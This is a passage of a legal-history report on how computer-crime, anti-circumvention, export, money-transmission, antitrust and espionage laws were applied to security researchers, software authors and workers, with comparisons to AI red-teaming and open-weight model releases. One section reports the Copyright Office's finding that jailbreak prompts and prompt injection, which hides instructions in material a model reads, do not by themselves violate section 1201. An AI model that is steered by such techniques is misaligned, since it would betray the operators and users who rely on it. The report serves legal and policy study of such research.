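A defendant cannot enforce either promise, because the policy ends with a statement that nobody may rely on it to create a right "enforceable at law by a party to litigation with the United States". A researcher charged in breach of the policy could complain to the department but could not ask a judge to dismiss the case on that ground. A new attorney general could withdraw the policy without consulting Congress, though none has done so yet, even after a change of president. The policy binds only federal prosecutors. State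 prosecutors have their own computer-crime laws, and Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* notes that companies can still bring civil suits under the CFAA.

### Section 1201 and the cases of 2001

Congress passed the DMCA in 1998, when record companies and film studios feared that perfect digital copies would destroy their business. Section 1201 contains two main bans, one on circumventing a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work and one on supplying tools for breaking such locks. Because almost all software is a copyrighted work, the section covers locks on cars, voting machines and medical devices as well as on films. Copyright owners can sue, and violating the section wilfully for commercial gain is a crime.

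Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, was the first researcher to come into conflict with the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). In September 2000 a music industry consortium, the Secure Digital Music Initiative, offered the public up to $10,000 to remove its experimental watermarks from recordings. Felten and his colleagues removed them but gave up the prize because claiming it would have meant keeping their methods secret. In April 2001, shortly before they were due to present a paper at a conference, a lawyer for the consortium and the Recording Industry Association of America warned Felten that publication could expose the team to action under the DMCA, and they withdrew the paper.

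The association then said it had never intended to sue. Felten asked a court to declare that he could publish, and he presented the paper that August. The judge dismissed his suit in November because there was no longer a real dispute. The threat had delayed the paper by about four months, and because the association never sued him, Felten never got a ruling that other researchers could rely on.

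In July 2001, FBI agents arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer, in Las Vegas after he gave a talk on weaknesses in e-book security at the DEF CON hacker conference. His employer, ElcomSoft, sold a program that removed the restrictions from Adobe's e-books. Adobe had complained to the FBI about the program, but after protests it called for his release. He spent about three weeks in custody. Prosecutors charged him and ElcomSoft with conspiracy and supplying circumvention tools, and let him go home in December in return for his testimony.

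The charges concerned the program, which ElcomSoft had sold commercially to American customers, though Sklyarov's supporters often described his arrest as punishment for a lecture. Such sales were close to what Congress had meant to stop. But the program also had lawful uses, such as letting owners back up their books or have them read aloud, and it was legal in Russia. The judge refused to strike down the law but told jurors they could convict only if ElcomSoft had known it was acting unlawfully. In December 2002 they acquitted the company on every count. The foreman said afterwards that jurors thought the product was illegal but did not believe the company had meant to break the law, so the acquittal gave little help to a researcher who knew about section 1201.

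Congress had written two exceptions into the DMCA to protect researchers, but both were too narrow for most of their work. The exception for encryption research requires a good-faith effort to get permission first, and courts must consider whether the researcher is properly trained or employed in the field. It did not clearly cover Felten, because a watermark is not encryption. The exception for security testing requires the authorisation of the computer's owner or operator, who may not want flaws found. Neither exception applies if the researcher violates another law, and both name the CFAA, so a researcher could not be sure of either one without knowing what "without authorization" meant in the CFAA.

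### Exemptions that expire

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress may exempt particular uses from the DMCA's ban on circumvention, on the recommendation of the head of the Copyright Office. Supporters of an exemption must show that the ban harms, or is likely to harm, people's ability to make lawful use of a particular class of works. The exemption lasts three years, after which someone must ask for it again. It covers only the act of breaking a lock. *Exemptions To Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works*, a Federal Register notice, explains that the Librarian cannot grant exemptions from the ban on supplying tools. A researcher may therefore have permission to break a lock but not to publish the software that another team would need to repeat the test.

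Researchers won two small exemptions in 2006 and 2010, for certain music discs and video games. The first general exemption, in 2015, covered only consumer devices, vehicles, voting machines and some medical devices, and most of it did not take effect until a year later. The Librarian removed the limit on devices in 2018 and, in 2021, dropped a condition that the research must break no other law. The exemption is still no defence under those other laws, and *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* warns researchers not to overlook this.

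Security researchers still need the 2015 exemption. Blaze and Bellovin, two computer scientists who helped obtain it, said in their August 2026 *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201* that copyright holders had threatened one of them with litigation in the previous three years over his work on voting systems. They also said they knew of software makers who had threatened journalists for reporting on security research. These are the petitioners' own accounts, given under penalty of perjury, and they name no companies.

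### The request to protect AI research

In 2023 a petitioner asked for a new exemption for research into whether AI systems are trustworthy, including tests for bias as well as security flaws. The existing exemption did not clearly cover bias research, since a biased answer is not a security flaw. The Hacking Policy Council's *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024), a record of a meeting with the Copyright Office, shows that the council and a group of academics supported an exemption not limited to security or safety. More than 350 people had signed an open letter about researchers' fear of legal action. Film, technology and news groups argued that such a broad exemption would invite piracy and could increase cyberattacks, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Hacking Exemption Strongly Opposed by Tech, Publishing Groups* (2024).

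The Librarian of Congress refused to exempt AI security research from section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act in October 2024. Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, had concluded that researchers' difficulties came from "third-party control of online platforms" and not from section 1201, as Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports. Most outside researchers test a model through its developer's website. When a developer stops them, it usually does so by closing their accounts, not by putting a lock on a copyrighted work. Suzy Wilson, the office's general counsel, told reporters that the decision did not judge the merits of the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201", according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The National Telecommunications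 and Information Administration, which advises on these exemptions, had favoured granting it.

The refusal was better for researchers than it sounds. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* explains that the office found that several common techniques do not violate section 1201 by themselves. These include jailbreak prompts, which are worded to get around a model's restrictions; prompt injection, which hides instructions in the material a model reads; and opening a new account after a developer has closed the old one.

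A researcher who opens a second account after the owner of a system revokes their access could face liability under the CFAA, even if copyright law protects them. The Justice Department's policy treats a person as unauthorised once the owner has clearly revoked their access, for example in a cease-and-desist letter that the person has received and understood. Researchers who study an open-weight model on their own machines largely avoid this problem because they don't need access to anyone else's computer.

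The next round of exemptions is under way. The U.S. Copyright Office announced on 28 October 2026 that it would recommend renewing every current exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which faces a fuller review (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*). Security research should therefore keep its exemption until October 2030. Research into AI bias and trustworthiness has no exemption, so the renewals do not help it. The office has sorted the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten groups. Supporters' evidence is due on 7 December 2026, opponents' on 22 February 2027, and final replies a month later.

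### How long the repairs took

| Broad rule | Partial repair | Years | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Exceeds authorized access" (1986) | *Van Buren* (2021) | 35 | Whether contracts can close a gate |
| The same phrase and "without authorization" (1984) | Justice Department policy on research (2022) | 36 and 38 | No enforceable right; civil suits and state charges |
| Ban on circumvention (1998) | First general exemption for security research (2015) | 17 | Renewal every three years; ban on supplying tools |

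Congress made none of these changes. After Swartz's death, Representative Zoe Lofgren and Senator Ron Wyden proposed "Aaron's Law", which would have removed "exceeds authorized access" from the CFAA and limited the crime to getting around technical barriers. It never came to a vote. Perlmutter told Congress in May 2026 that some copyright exemptions should become permanent, according to ARL's *US Copyright Register Perlmutter Addresses Law and Policy Issues During Oversight Hearing*, but only new legislation can make them permanent.

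Part of the delay came from the lack of a good test case. The Supreme Court could not interpret the CFAA until someone lost under it and appealed on the right question. Drew won in the trial court, Swartz died before trial, and Auernheimer won his appeal because he had been tried in the wrong district. Felten's opponents backed down. The Court finally ruled in the case of a police officer who had searched a licence plate database for money, and researchers benefited from that ruling.

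The CFAA (1986) and section 1201 (1998) apply to anyone, carry prison terms and allow companies to sue. The state AI laws impose only civil penalties, and only on developers. A researcher who tests a closed model without permission in 2026 therefore faces more legal risk under the two older laws than under SB 53.

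## Export and money-transmission laws used against authors of open code

Unlike Swartz and Auernheimer, who got into trouble over other people's systems, Phil Zimmermann and Roman Storm got into trouble over software they wrote and published for anyone to use. Federal officials investigated Zimmermann under arms-export rules, and a jury convicted Storm under a money-transmission law. Developers of open-weight models are in a similar position because they too release something powerful that they cannot take back.

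### Encryption as a munition

In 1991 Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that encrypted email so strongly that outsiders had no practical way to read it. Copies went up on the internet that June and soon spread abroad. At the time, American law classed strong encryption software as a munition, alongside missiles and tanks, and exporting it without a licence was punishable by up to ten years in prison. In February 1993 customs investigators began asking how PGP had left the country.

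The government had a serious reason for the controls, because its intelligence agencies relied on reading foreign communications. A free program that anyone could copy threatened that work more than any single foreign sale would. Officials had put encryption software on the munitions list deliberately, not through a stray phrase like the one used against Yates. But the licensing system was designed for companies with a product and a foreign customer, and it was unclear whether putting a file on an American server that foreigners could reach counted as exporting it. Zimmermann spent three years under threat of indictment before prosecutors closed the case in January 1996, without charges or an explanation.

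The rules also treated the same code differently depending on its format. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code, the human-readable text of the program, as a book. The controls did not cover printed books, so anyone could legally mail one abroad, where the recipient could scan the pages and rebuild the working program.

### Bernstein and Junger

Two academics challenged the rules in court. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995, arguing that this was a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get official permission before they speak. American courts rarely tolerate such rules. He won before the trial judge and then, in May 1999, by two votes to one before a federal appeals panel. The majority held that programmers use source code to exchange ideas,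 much as mathematicians use equations, and that the licensing rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion. The dissenting judge thought source code was mainly a tool for making a computer do something. The full appeals court withdrew the decision so that it could rehear the case. The government rewrote its rules before the rehearing, which never took place, so the case left no binding appellate precedent.

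Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. Officials told him that he could export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code without a licence, but not an electronic version. He lost in the trial court. In April 2000 the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit reversed that ruling and held that the First Amendment protects source code. The court said the government may still regulate code because of what it does, if the rule serves a substantial interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. *Junger* is the surviving precedent, but it gives programmers less protection than the slogan "code is speech" suggests.

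### The exclusion for published code

In January 2000 the Commerce Department, which had taken over most encryption controls from the State Department, let people publish encryption source code online without waiting for a licence, as long as they emailed the government a link. Under later versions of the rule, publicly available encryption source code and the programs compiled from it fall outside the export regulations. Only authors who use non-standard cryptography still have to send the email.

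This repair took seven years from the start of the Zimmermann investigation, much less time than the repairs to the computer-crime and copyright laws took. Bernstein's lawsuit and the software industry both helped. The industry wanted to sell encryption abroad, and it had more money at stake than any ally security researchers have had.

Open-weight models benefit from an older and broader exclusion. The export regulations do not cover "published" software or technology, meaning material that the public can obtain and is free to pass on. When the Biden administration wrote the first export controls on model weights in January 2025, it covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations but left out published weights, reasoning that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind those controls,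 but the exclusion for published material does not depend on them. A model that people call open might not count as published if the developer chooses who may download the weights or the licence forbids sharing them.

The exclusion is also easy to narrow, because it is a regulation and not a statute. The Commerce Department narrowed it in 2020 for files that a 3D printer can use to make a gun, which stay under export control even after someone has posted them publicly. Export law would let the department write a similar exception for model weights without first inviting public comment. An order of June 2026 showed that officials remain willing to use export powers on AI.

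### How Tornado Cash works

Storm, Roman Semenov and Alexey Pertsev launched Tornado Cash in 2019 on Ethereum, a public ledger of cryptocurrency payments. Anyone who learns a person's Ethereum address can see what that person owns and whom they pay. Tornado Cash is a mixer, a tool that hides the link between sender and recipient.

A user deposits a fixed sum, such as 10 ether (Ethereum's currency), into a pool with other people's deposits. The user's computer generates a secret number and sends the pool a scrambled version of it. Later, the user asks the pool to pay 10 ether to a new address and supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the user knows the secret behind one of the deposits without revealing which one. A second number tied to the deposit prevents anyone from withdrawing it twice. Observers can see each deposit and withdrawal, but if hundreds of people have deposited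 10 ether, observers cannot tell whose money has left.

The pools are smart contracts, programs that run automatically on the ledger, so no employee holds the money or approves withdrawals. In May 2020 the founders gave up their power to change the pools, so even they could no longer shut them down. But they kept running a website that made the pools easy to use. Many users also relied on relayers, third parties who paid the network fee for a withdrawal in return for a cut. From 2022, relayers who wanted to be listed on the website had to hold a token called TORN, and the founders owned a lot of it.

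Mixers have lawful uses. Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin said he had used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine without exposing the recipients. Thieves also use it to hide where stolen money goes.

### The 2022 sanctions and Van Loon

The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022. Investigators had determined that criminals used it to launder more than $7 billion, according to the law firm Willkie (2025), including $455 million stolen by the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking team. That theft was the largest known cryptocurrency heist at the time. But the $7 billion total was close to the value of everything that had passed through Tornado Cash, lawful or not. Elliptic, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, put the proceeds of crime at about $1.5 billion.

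Sanctions usually freeze the assets of a person or an organisation, but the Treasury listed the addresses of the pools themselves, which made it illegal for Americans to use the pools. GitHub, the main website for sharing code, removed the project's source code the same day and suspended its developers' accounts. The Treasury explained a month later that Americans could still copy, discuss and publish the code, and GitHub then restored it. This was a clear case of indirect restriction, because a company under legal pressure removed code that the government said it had not banned people from publishing.

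Six users sued, with funding from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The sanctions relied on a 1977 statute that lets the president block "property" in which a foreigner has an interest. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, decided in November 2024, a federal appeals court held that the unchangeable pools are not property, because nobody owns them or can stop others from using them. The judges accepted that this put a tool useful to criminals beyond the reach of sanctions, but thought only Congress could close the gap. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

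*Van Loon* took more than two years and was decided narrowly. It does not cover smart contracts that someone can still alter, and it does not protect the people who wrote the code.

### The case against Roman Storm

Congress made it a crime to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business in 1992, aiming at remittance firms used by drug traffickers. After the attacks of September 2001, it extended the offence to businesses that transmit money they know is linked to crime, whether or not they have a licence. In August 2023, prosecutors in New York charged Storm with conspiring to commit this offence, to launder money and to evade sanctions on North Korea. The first charge carries up to five years in prison, and the other two carry up to 20 years each.

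Prosecutors argued that Storm had done much more than write code. They said that he and his partners ran a business combining the website, the relayers and the pools, and that it moved more than $1 billion in criminal money, including hundreds of millions for North Korea. The founders knew about this, in part because large thefts were visible on the public ledger. Victims of hacks wrote to Storm for help, and he told them he could do nothing. In April 2022 the US government named the Lazarus Group as the thief in the record heist and sanctioned the address holding the money. The founders then made the website reject deposits from sanctioned addresses. Prosecutors argued that the founders knew the filter was useless, because the thieves only had to move the money to another address first, and that they kept the website running anyway. Storm also made millions of dollars from TORN. Jurors saw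 a photograph of him in a T-shirt showing a washing machine with the Tornado Cash logo.

Storm's lawyers answered that he never held anyone's money and could not freeze or return it. They also said that a stricter filter would have stopped only people who used the website, since anyone with some technical skill could reach the pools directly, and that he had built a privacy tool and never intended to help thieves. But Judge Katherine Polk Failla had ruled before the trial that someone can be a money transmitter without controlling the money, which greatly weakened the first argument.

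In August 2025 the jury convicted Storm of conspiracy to operate an unlicensed money-transmitting business and could not agree on the other two charges. Prosecutors had dropped their claim that he had failed to register the business, so the conviction was based on his knowledge that the money was criminal rather than on a missing licence.

The case was still unresolved in late 2026. Storm asked Failla to acquit him, and at a hearing in April she signalled that a decision might take some time, according to The Defiant's *Tornado Cash Developer Roman Storm Awaits Judge's Ruling on Acquittal Bid*. Protos' *Judge can’t decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted* reports that a prosecutor at the same hearing implied that users whose funds mixed with criminal funds might also be liable. That would extend liability from the software's author to its innocent users, though no such user has been charged.

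Storm's lawyers also cited *Cox v. Sony*, a recent Supreme Court case about whether an internet provider is liable for its customers' music piracy. Prosecutors, who want to retry Storm on the two undecided charges, replied that his conduct "bears no resemblance to the conduct at issue in Cox", according to a timeline by Inner City Press (2026). The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports that Failla first set the retrial for October 2026, then moved it to 26 April 2027 while the acquittal motion was still pending. By then Pertsev, whom Dutch police had arrested two days after the 2022 sanctions, had appealed against his Dutch money-laundering conviction.

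### Samourai Wallet

Keonne Rodriguez and William Lonergan Hill, who founded the Bitcoin mixer Samourai Wallet, received prison sentences of five and four years in November 2025. Samourai's users, like Tornado Cash's, kept control of their coins, so developers of privacy software often mention the two cases together, but the evidence against Samourai's founders was much more damaging.

Hill advertised Samourai on a forum for illegal marketplaces, where he recommended it to a user who wanted to "clean dirty BTC", according to the IRS's *Founders of Samourai Wallet cryptocurrency mixing service sentenced* (2025). In 2020 Rodriguez publicly encouraged people who had hacked a social media platform to send their takings to Samourai, and in a private message he called mixing "money laundering for bitcoin". More than $2 billion passed through the service, and prosecutors traced over $237 million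 of it to crimes such as drug dealing, fraud and murder for hire. The founders collected over $6 million in fees. They also kept running the service, which arranged each round of mixing, so they could have stopped it at any time.

Staff at the Treasury's financial-crimes bureau told prosecutors in 2023 that Samourai probably did not count as a money transmitter under the bureau's own guidance, because it never took custody of users' coins. Prosecutors brought charges anyway, and the defence learned of the conversation only in 2025. Both developers pleaded guilty, so no appeals court will rule on the disagreement. The plea deal spared them a laundering charge with a 20-year maximum and left a charge with a maximum of five, the kind of bargain Stuntz described.

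A third mixer case has even less bearing on open code, because Bitcoin Fog took possession of its customers' coins and so was a money transmitter in the ordinary sense. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who ran the service, after rejecting his objections to the venue and the forensic evidence, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*.

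### Attempts to protect developers

Two weeks after the Storm verdict, the head of the Justice Department's criminal division said that writing code without ill intent is not a crime. He said the department would not bring new charges of knowingly transmitting criminal money against developers of truly decentralised software who have no custody of users' assets. Such prosecutions had already become uncommon. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Mixer Co-Founder Gets Four Years in Money-Laundering Case* (2025) describes Samourai as one of the rare cryptocurrency prosecutions under the Trump administration. But the announcement did not cover laundering or sanctions charges, and seven months later prosecutors asked for a date to retry Storm on those charges. A later attorney general can also withdraw the policy, as with the department's promise to security researchers.

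Congress has come close to doing more. The Clarity Act, a bill on cryptocurrency regulation, included a title on protecting software developers. Under a 2026 draft from the Senate Banking Committee, nobody would fall under the main securities-trading law merely for "developing, publishing" or assembling the software behind a blockchain system. The protection would cover past and future conduct, but not running or maintaining the system afterwards, and fraud rules would still apply. It would not have helped Storm, because it concerned securities law.

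A separate part of the bill, the Blockchain Regulatory Certainty Act, would stop the law from treating developers as money transmitters if they cannot control users' funds. The Fraternal Order of Police, a large police union, opposed the Clarity Act in April 2026 because of these provisions but endorsed it in July, according to Paul Hastings' *Senate releases updated Clarity Act text*. *US Republicans Release Final CLARITY Act Text* (Ng, 2026) describes a final offer in which Republican senators revised the provisions again. Police had reason to worry, because a rule based only on control of funds could also protect a developer who knows which thieves are using the software and welcomes them.

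On 15 September 2026 the Senate voted 49 to 50 on a motion to advance the bill, which needed 60 votes. All the Democrats and four Republicans voted against it, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026). The dispute over developers was one of several, and the one over officials' own cryptocurrency holdings dominated the final negotiations. Small groups that need legislation often face this difficulty, because their protection is part of a much larger bill and fails with it.

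### How well the analogy fits open-weight models

| | PGP | Tornado Cash | Samourai | Typical open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control after release | None | None over the pools after May 2020 | Ran the mixing service | None over downloaded copies |
| Continuing operation | None needed | Website and list of relayers | Servers | None needed, though many developers also sell access |
| Income from use | None at first | Tokens | Fees | None from downloads |
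| Knowledge of crimes | General | Specific thefts | Specific, and invited | Usually general |

An open-weight release most resembles PGP. The developer publishes a file, strangers use it for good and bad purposes, and nobody can recall the copies. If officials punished publication itself, Storm's defence that he could not stop the pools would apply even more strongly to a developer who runs no service.

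Storm's conviction is weaker evidence of danger to such a developer. Prosecutors relied on what he did after publication, when he kept a website running, profited as use grew and learned of particular thefts while they were going on. A developer who only uploads weights does none of this and cannot see what people do with their copies. Storm's crime was transmitting criminal money, and no American frontier AI law creates an equivalent crime of supplying a model that criminals use. SB 1047 would have come closer by making developers liable for some harm done with copies of their models.

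The differences are smaller for companies that do more than publish. Several developers of open-weight models also sell access to those models on their own servers, where they can see misuse and earn money from it. Platforms that host other people's models also run a continuing service, and may receive complaints about a particular model, much as Storm received emails from victims. Even if a large developer runs no service, a prosecutor or a plaintiff's lawyer could later quote its safety framework as proof that it had foreseen the harm. General foresight falls well short of knowing about a particular crime, but a company's lawyers might advise against releasing the weights rather than test that distinction in court.

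Free-speech law may protect model weights less than it protected PGP. *Junger* covers source code because programmers read it and learn from it. Nobody can read a file of several hundred billion numbers that way, so a court might treat the file as a machine rather than as speech. Developers could answer that researchers study weights directly and that publishing them is now an ordinary way to share scientific results. The Supreme Court has not decided the question.

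How a law restricts publication may therefore matter more than whether weights count as speech. Bernstein objected to needing permission before he could publish. SB 53 lets developers release a model without permission, whereas the licences in the proposed MONITOR Act would bring back the requirement that Bernstein fought. The Act's supporters can argue, much as the government did about encryption, that the release of a dangerous model, unlike a late report, cannot be put right afterwards.

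## Antitrust, secrecy and fraud laws that failed workers and whistleblowers

Unlike Zimmermann and Storm, who worked for themselves, an employee who goes on strike or reports wrongdoing faces an employer with more money and, often, better access to officials. The 1894 injunction against Eugene Debs came early in a half-century of Sherman Act cases that companies and the federal government brought against unions. Later, prosecutors used the Espionage Act, which Congress aimed mainly at spies, to imprison some insiders who exposed wrongdoing. Officials and judges read the Sarbanes-Oxley Act so narrowly that it failed to protect others.

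### Strikes as restraints of trade

The Sherman Act prohibits any contract, "combination in the form of trust or otherwise", or conspiracy that restrains trade between states or with foreign countries. Trusts were arrangements through which a few industrialists controlled oil, sugar and other goods. But a strike is also a combination, and one on the docks or railways stops trade.

In November 1892 a dispute over pay and conditions among cart drivers and warehouse workers in New Orleans grew into a general strike. Government lawyers sued the unions under the Sherman Act. In March 1893, after the strike had ended, a federal judge granted an injunction forbidding such conduct. He held that Congress had meant the Act to cover combinations of labour as well as capital. Attorney General Richard Olney, a former railway lawyer, disagreed. In his annual report for 1893, quoted in Paul (2016), he called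 this use of the Act a "perversion of a law from the real purpose of its authors".

The following summer Olney's department used the Act in the same way. The American Railway Union had told its members not to work on trains with Pullman sleeping cars, in support of strikers at the Pullman factory, and traffic stopped across much of the Midwest and West. On 2 July 1894 government lawyers asked a Chicago court for an injunction against Debs, the union's president, and got it the same day. Olney was less active against business. *Sherman Anti-Trust Act*, an encyclopedia entry, quotes him as taking responsibility for "not prosecuting under a law I believed to be no good". Letwin's *First Decade of the Sherman Act* (1959) observes that "no prosecutor can avoid acting as a policy maker".

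Berman's *Labor and the Sherman Act* (1930) describes what happened to the strike's leaders. In December 1894 a judge found Debs and his associates guilty of contempt for disobeying the injunction and sentenced them to between three and six months in jail. Prosecutors had also charged them with criminal conspiracy but dropped that case after the trial began. In California a jury could not agree on similar charges against other strikers. A judge could punish contempt without a jury, so the injunction was more dependable against strikers than a prosecution.

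The Supreme Court upheld the injunction in May 1895, relying on the federal government's general power over interstate commerce and the mail rather than on the Sherman Act. Four months earlier it had refused to apply the Act to the sugar trust. *Restructuring American Antitrust Law* (Phillips-Sawyer, 2023) explains that the justices classed sugar refining as manufacturing, which they left to the states.

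Most successful prosecutions under the Sherman Act between 1890 and 1897 targeted labour rather than business, according to Hovenkamp's *Labor Conspiracies in American Law* (1988). Vaheesan's *Accommodating Capital and Policing Labor* (2019) repeats this count, along with Hovenkamp's warning that ten of the 12 labour cases arose from the Pullman strike. Berman's list, which is organised by lawsuit, contains only six government cases against labour in the 1890s, five of them from the same strike. The count therefore mostly reflects what officials did in one national emergency and is a poor guide to how often they used the Act against ordinary unions.

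### The Danbury hatters

Employers could also sue under the Sherman Act for three times their losses. Dietrich Loewe, a hat manufacturer in Danbury, Connecticut, refused to recognise the United Hatters union, which had organised 70 of the country's 82 hat firms. According to vLex's *Loewe v. Lawlor 208 U.S. 274 (1908)*, the few non-union firms paid their workers less and could undersell the others, so each one threatened jobs at the unionised firms. In 1902 the union called a strike at Loewe's factory and a boycott of shops that sold his hats. Lawyers call this kind of boycott a secondary boycott, because it puts pressure on businesses outside the original dispute.

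Loewe sued Martin Lawlor, the union's business agent, and more than 200 members, and his lawyers obtained a legal hold on the hatters' homes and savings. In *Loewe v. Lawlor* (1908), the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act applied to the boycott. A jury later put Loewe's losses at $80,000. Triple damages and legal costs brought the judgment to about $252,000, which the Court upheld in 1915. Donations from other union members eventually paid most of it.

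Only each state's attorney general can seek penalties under the frontier AI laws of California and New York, so a company could not use those laws to sue a small lab the way Loewe sued the hatters.

The Sherman Act was only one of the legal tools employers had against unions. *Beyond the Labor Exemption* (Andrias 2023) cites a count of at least 4,300 injunctions against union activity between 1880 and 1930. Judges based many of these on older common law. But Hovenkamp argues that the Act left unions worse off. Under the common law, courts would refuse to enforce an agreement among workers to fix wages, but the government and third parties usually could not challenge one until the Act let them.

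Some of the unions were also fair targets. In several cases on Berman's list, Chicago unions had agreed with local manufacturers to keep out goods made elsewhere, which is close to the kind of cartel Congress wanted to stop.

### What Congress intended for unions

Senators had noticed the danger to unions before they passed the Sherman Act. The first draft prohibited combinations that tended to raise consumer prices, which a union may do by winning higher wages. Senator John Sherman, the bill's sponsor, said that workers' combinations "are not affected in the slightest degree". When colleagues remained worried, he proposed an express exemption for labour and farm organisations, and the Senate adopted it. The Judiciary Committee then replaced the bill with a new text about restraint of trade that contained no exemption, and none of the senators who had asked for one complained.

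Paul and Vaheesan both infer that these senators thought the new wording did not cover unions and so needed no exemption for them. The Supreme Court drew the opposite conclusion in *Loewe*, treating the missing exemption as one Congress had considered and rejected. Hovenkamp also argues that the Act effectively brought the old idea of unions as conspiracies into federal law.

Most senators who spoke on the subject wanted to leave unions alone, which supports Paul and Vaheesan. But of the two committee members who did most of the redrafting, George Hoar thought unions essential and George Edmunds had opposed exempting them. Congress may therefore have had no single intention. Sherman's assurance did not help the hatters because Congress had not put it in the statute.

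### Why the Clayton Act failed

Samuel Gompers, president of the American Federation of Labor, campaigned to exempt unions from antitrust law and thought the Clayton Act of 1914 had done so. He called it labour's Magna Carta. Section 6 declared that human labour "is not a commodity or article of commerce" and that antitrust law did not forbid unions to exist or prevent their members from "lawfully carrying out the legitimate objects thereof". Section 20 restricted injunctions against peaceful strikes and persuasion in disputes between employers and employees.

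The Supreme Court relied on the words "lawfully" and "legitimate" in section 6 of the Clayton Act to narrow the protection it gave unions. Duplex, a Michigan company, was the only one of the country's four makers of newspaper printing presses that did not recognise the machinists' union. After a strike at its factory failed, union members in New York refused to haul, install or repair its presses. In *Duplex Printing Press Co. v. Deering* (1921), the Court ruled 6–3 for the company. It held that section 6 protected only conduct that was already lawful, which a secondary boycott was not. It also held that section 20 protected only people directly involved in a dispute with their own employer, which excluded the machinists in New York. The majority wrote that Congress had in mind "particular industrial controversies, not a general class war". Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, arguing that machinists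 everywhere had a stake in the dispute because Duplex's lower costs threatened union terms at its three competitors.

The Clayton Act even strengthened employers by letting private companies seek injunctions under the Sherman Act, which only the government could do before 1914. Duplex used this new right. Vaheesan, citing Siegel, Connolly and Walker (1975), in *The Antitrust Exemption for Labor*, reports that nearly 80 per cent of antitrust cases against labour between 1890 and 1929 came after Congress passed the exemption. Union membership also grew in those years, which probably accounts for part of the increase.

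Government lawyers continued to use antitrust law against strikes. During the 1922 national strike of railway repair workers, the attorney general obtained an order that, by Berman's account, forbade almost any act that might help the strike continue.

### Why the Norris-LaGuardia Act held

In 1932 Congress left aside the question of which union aims were legitimate and instead took away much of the federal courts' power to issue injunctions. The Norris-LaGuardia Act covered "any case involving or growing out of any labor dispute" (quoted in Hafiz, 2025), and it defined such disputes to include those between people who did not "stand in the proximate relation of employer and employee". That definition reversed *Duplex*, because machinists in New York could now have a labour dispute with a company in Michigan.

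| | Clayton Act (1914) | Norris-LaGuardia Act (1932) |
|---|---|---|
| Main method | Declares that antitrust law does not forbid unions | Limits courts' power to issue injunctions |
| Protected conduct | "Lawfully" pursuing "legitimate objects", and listed peaceful acts | A longer list of acts, including strikes and peaceful publicity |
| Parties to a dispute | Employers and employees | Also people in the same industry who work for someone else |
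| Gap | Judges decide which aims are legitimate | Damages suits and prosecutions |

The gap for damages suits was serious. After a violent strike in 1937, Republic Steel sued union organisations and nearly 700 individual strikers for $7.5 million under the antitrust laws, according to Time's *Labor Union Buster*. The Supreme Court made such claims harder in *Apex Hosiery Co. v. Leader* (1940), which concerned a sit-down strike at a Philadelphia stocking factory. The company had won triple damages at trial, but an appeals court overturned the award and the Supreme Court refused to restore it. Justice Harlan Stone held that the Sherman Act protected competition in the market for goods, which the strikers had not set out to suppress.

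The criminal prosecution of William Hutcheson, president of the carpenters' union, tested the other gap, because the Norris-LaGuardia Act mentioned only injunctions. The Justice Department had begun a campaign against restraints of trade in the building industry, and Miller's *Antitrust Labor Problems* notes that some of the resulting indictments named unions and their leaders. Hutcheson's members had gone on strike against the brewer Anheuser-Busch and called for a boycott of its beer because the company had given a rival union the job of dismantling machinery.

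In *United States v. Hutcheson* (1941), Justice Felix Frankfurter, who had helped draft the 1932 Norris-LaGuardia Act, read it together with the Sherman and Clayton Acts. He reasoned that Congress could not have meant to leave a peaceful boycott a crime after barring judges from stopping it. A union is therefore protected as long as it acts in its own interest and does not combine with outside groups, such as employers. Justice Owen Roberts dissented, arguing that the Court was creating an exemption Congress had refused to grant.

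Better drafting only partly explains the different outcome. By 1941 President Franklin Roosevelt had appointed most of the justices, and they were far more sympathetic to unions than the Court of 1921. The earlier justices might have found a way around the new wording too, but it would have been harder because Congress had withdrawn a power from judges instead of asking them to assess a union's aims.

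Even then, the protection covered only people who counted as workers. In 1942 the Supreme Court held that fishermen who sold their catch to packing companies were businessmen, so their dispute over prices was not a labour dispute and the Sherman Act still applied to them. Vaheesan argues that independent contractors have the same problem today.

### From spies to leakers

Debs went back to prison in 1919, this time under the Espionage Act. Congress had passed the act in June 1917, two months after the United States entered the First World War. It punished spying, as well as attempts to obstruct military recruitment or cause disloyalty in the armed forces. Debs received a ten-year sentence for an anti-war speech in Ohio, and President Warren Harding released him in December 1921.

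Prosecutors now use a different part of the Act against people who give documents to the press. That part forbids anyone to "willfully" pass information "relating to the national defense" to a person not entitled to receive it, and it does not distinguish between a foreign agent and a newspaper reporter. Each offence carries up to ten years in prison.

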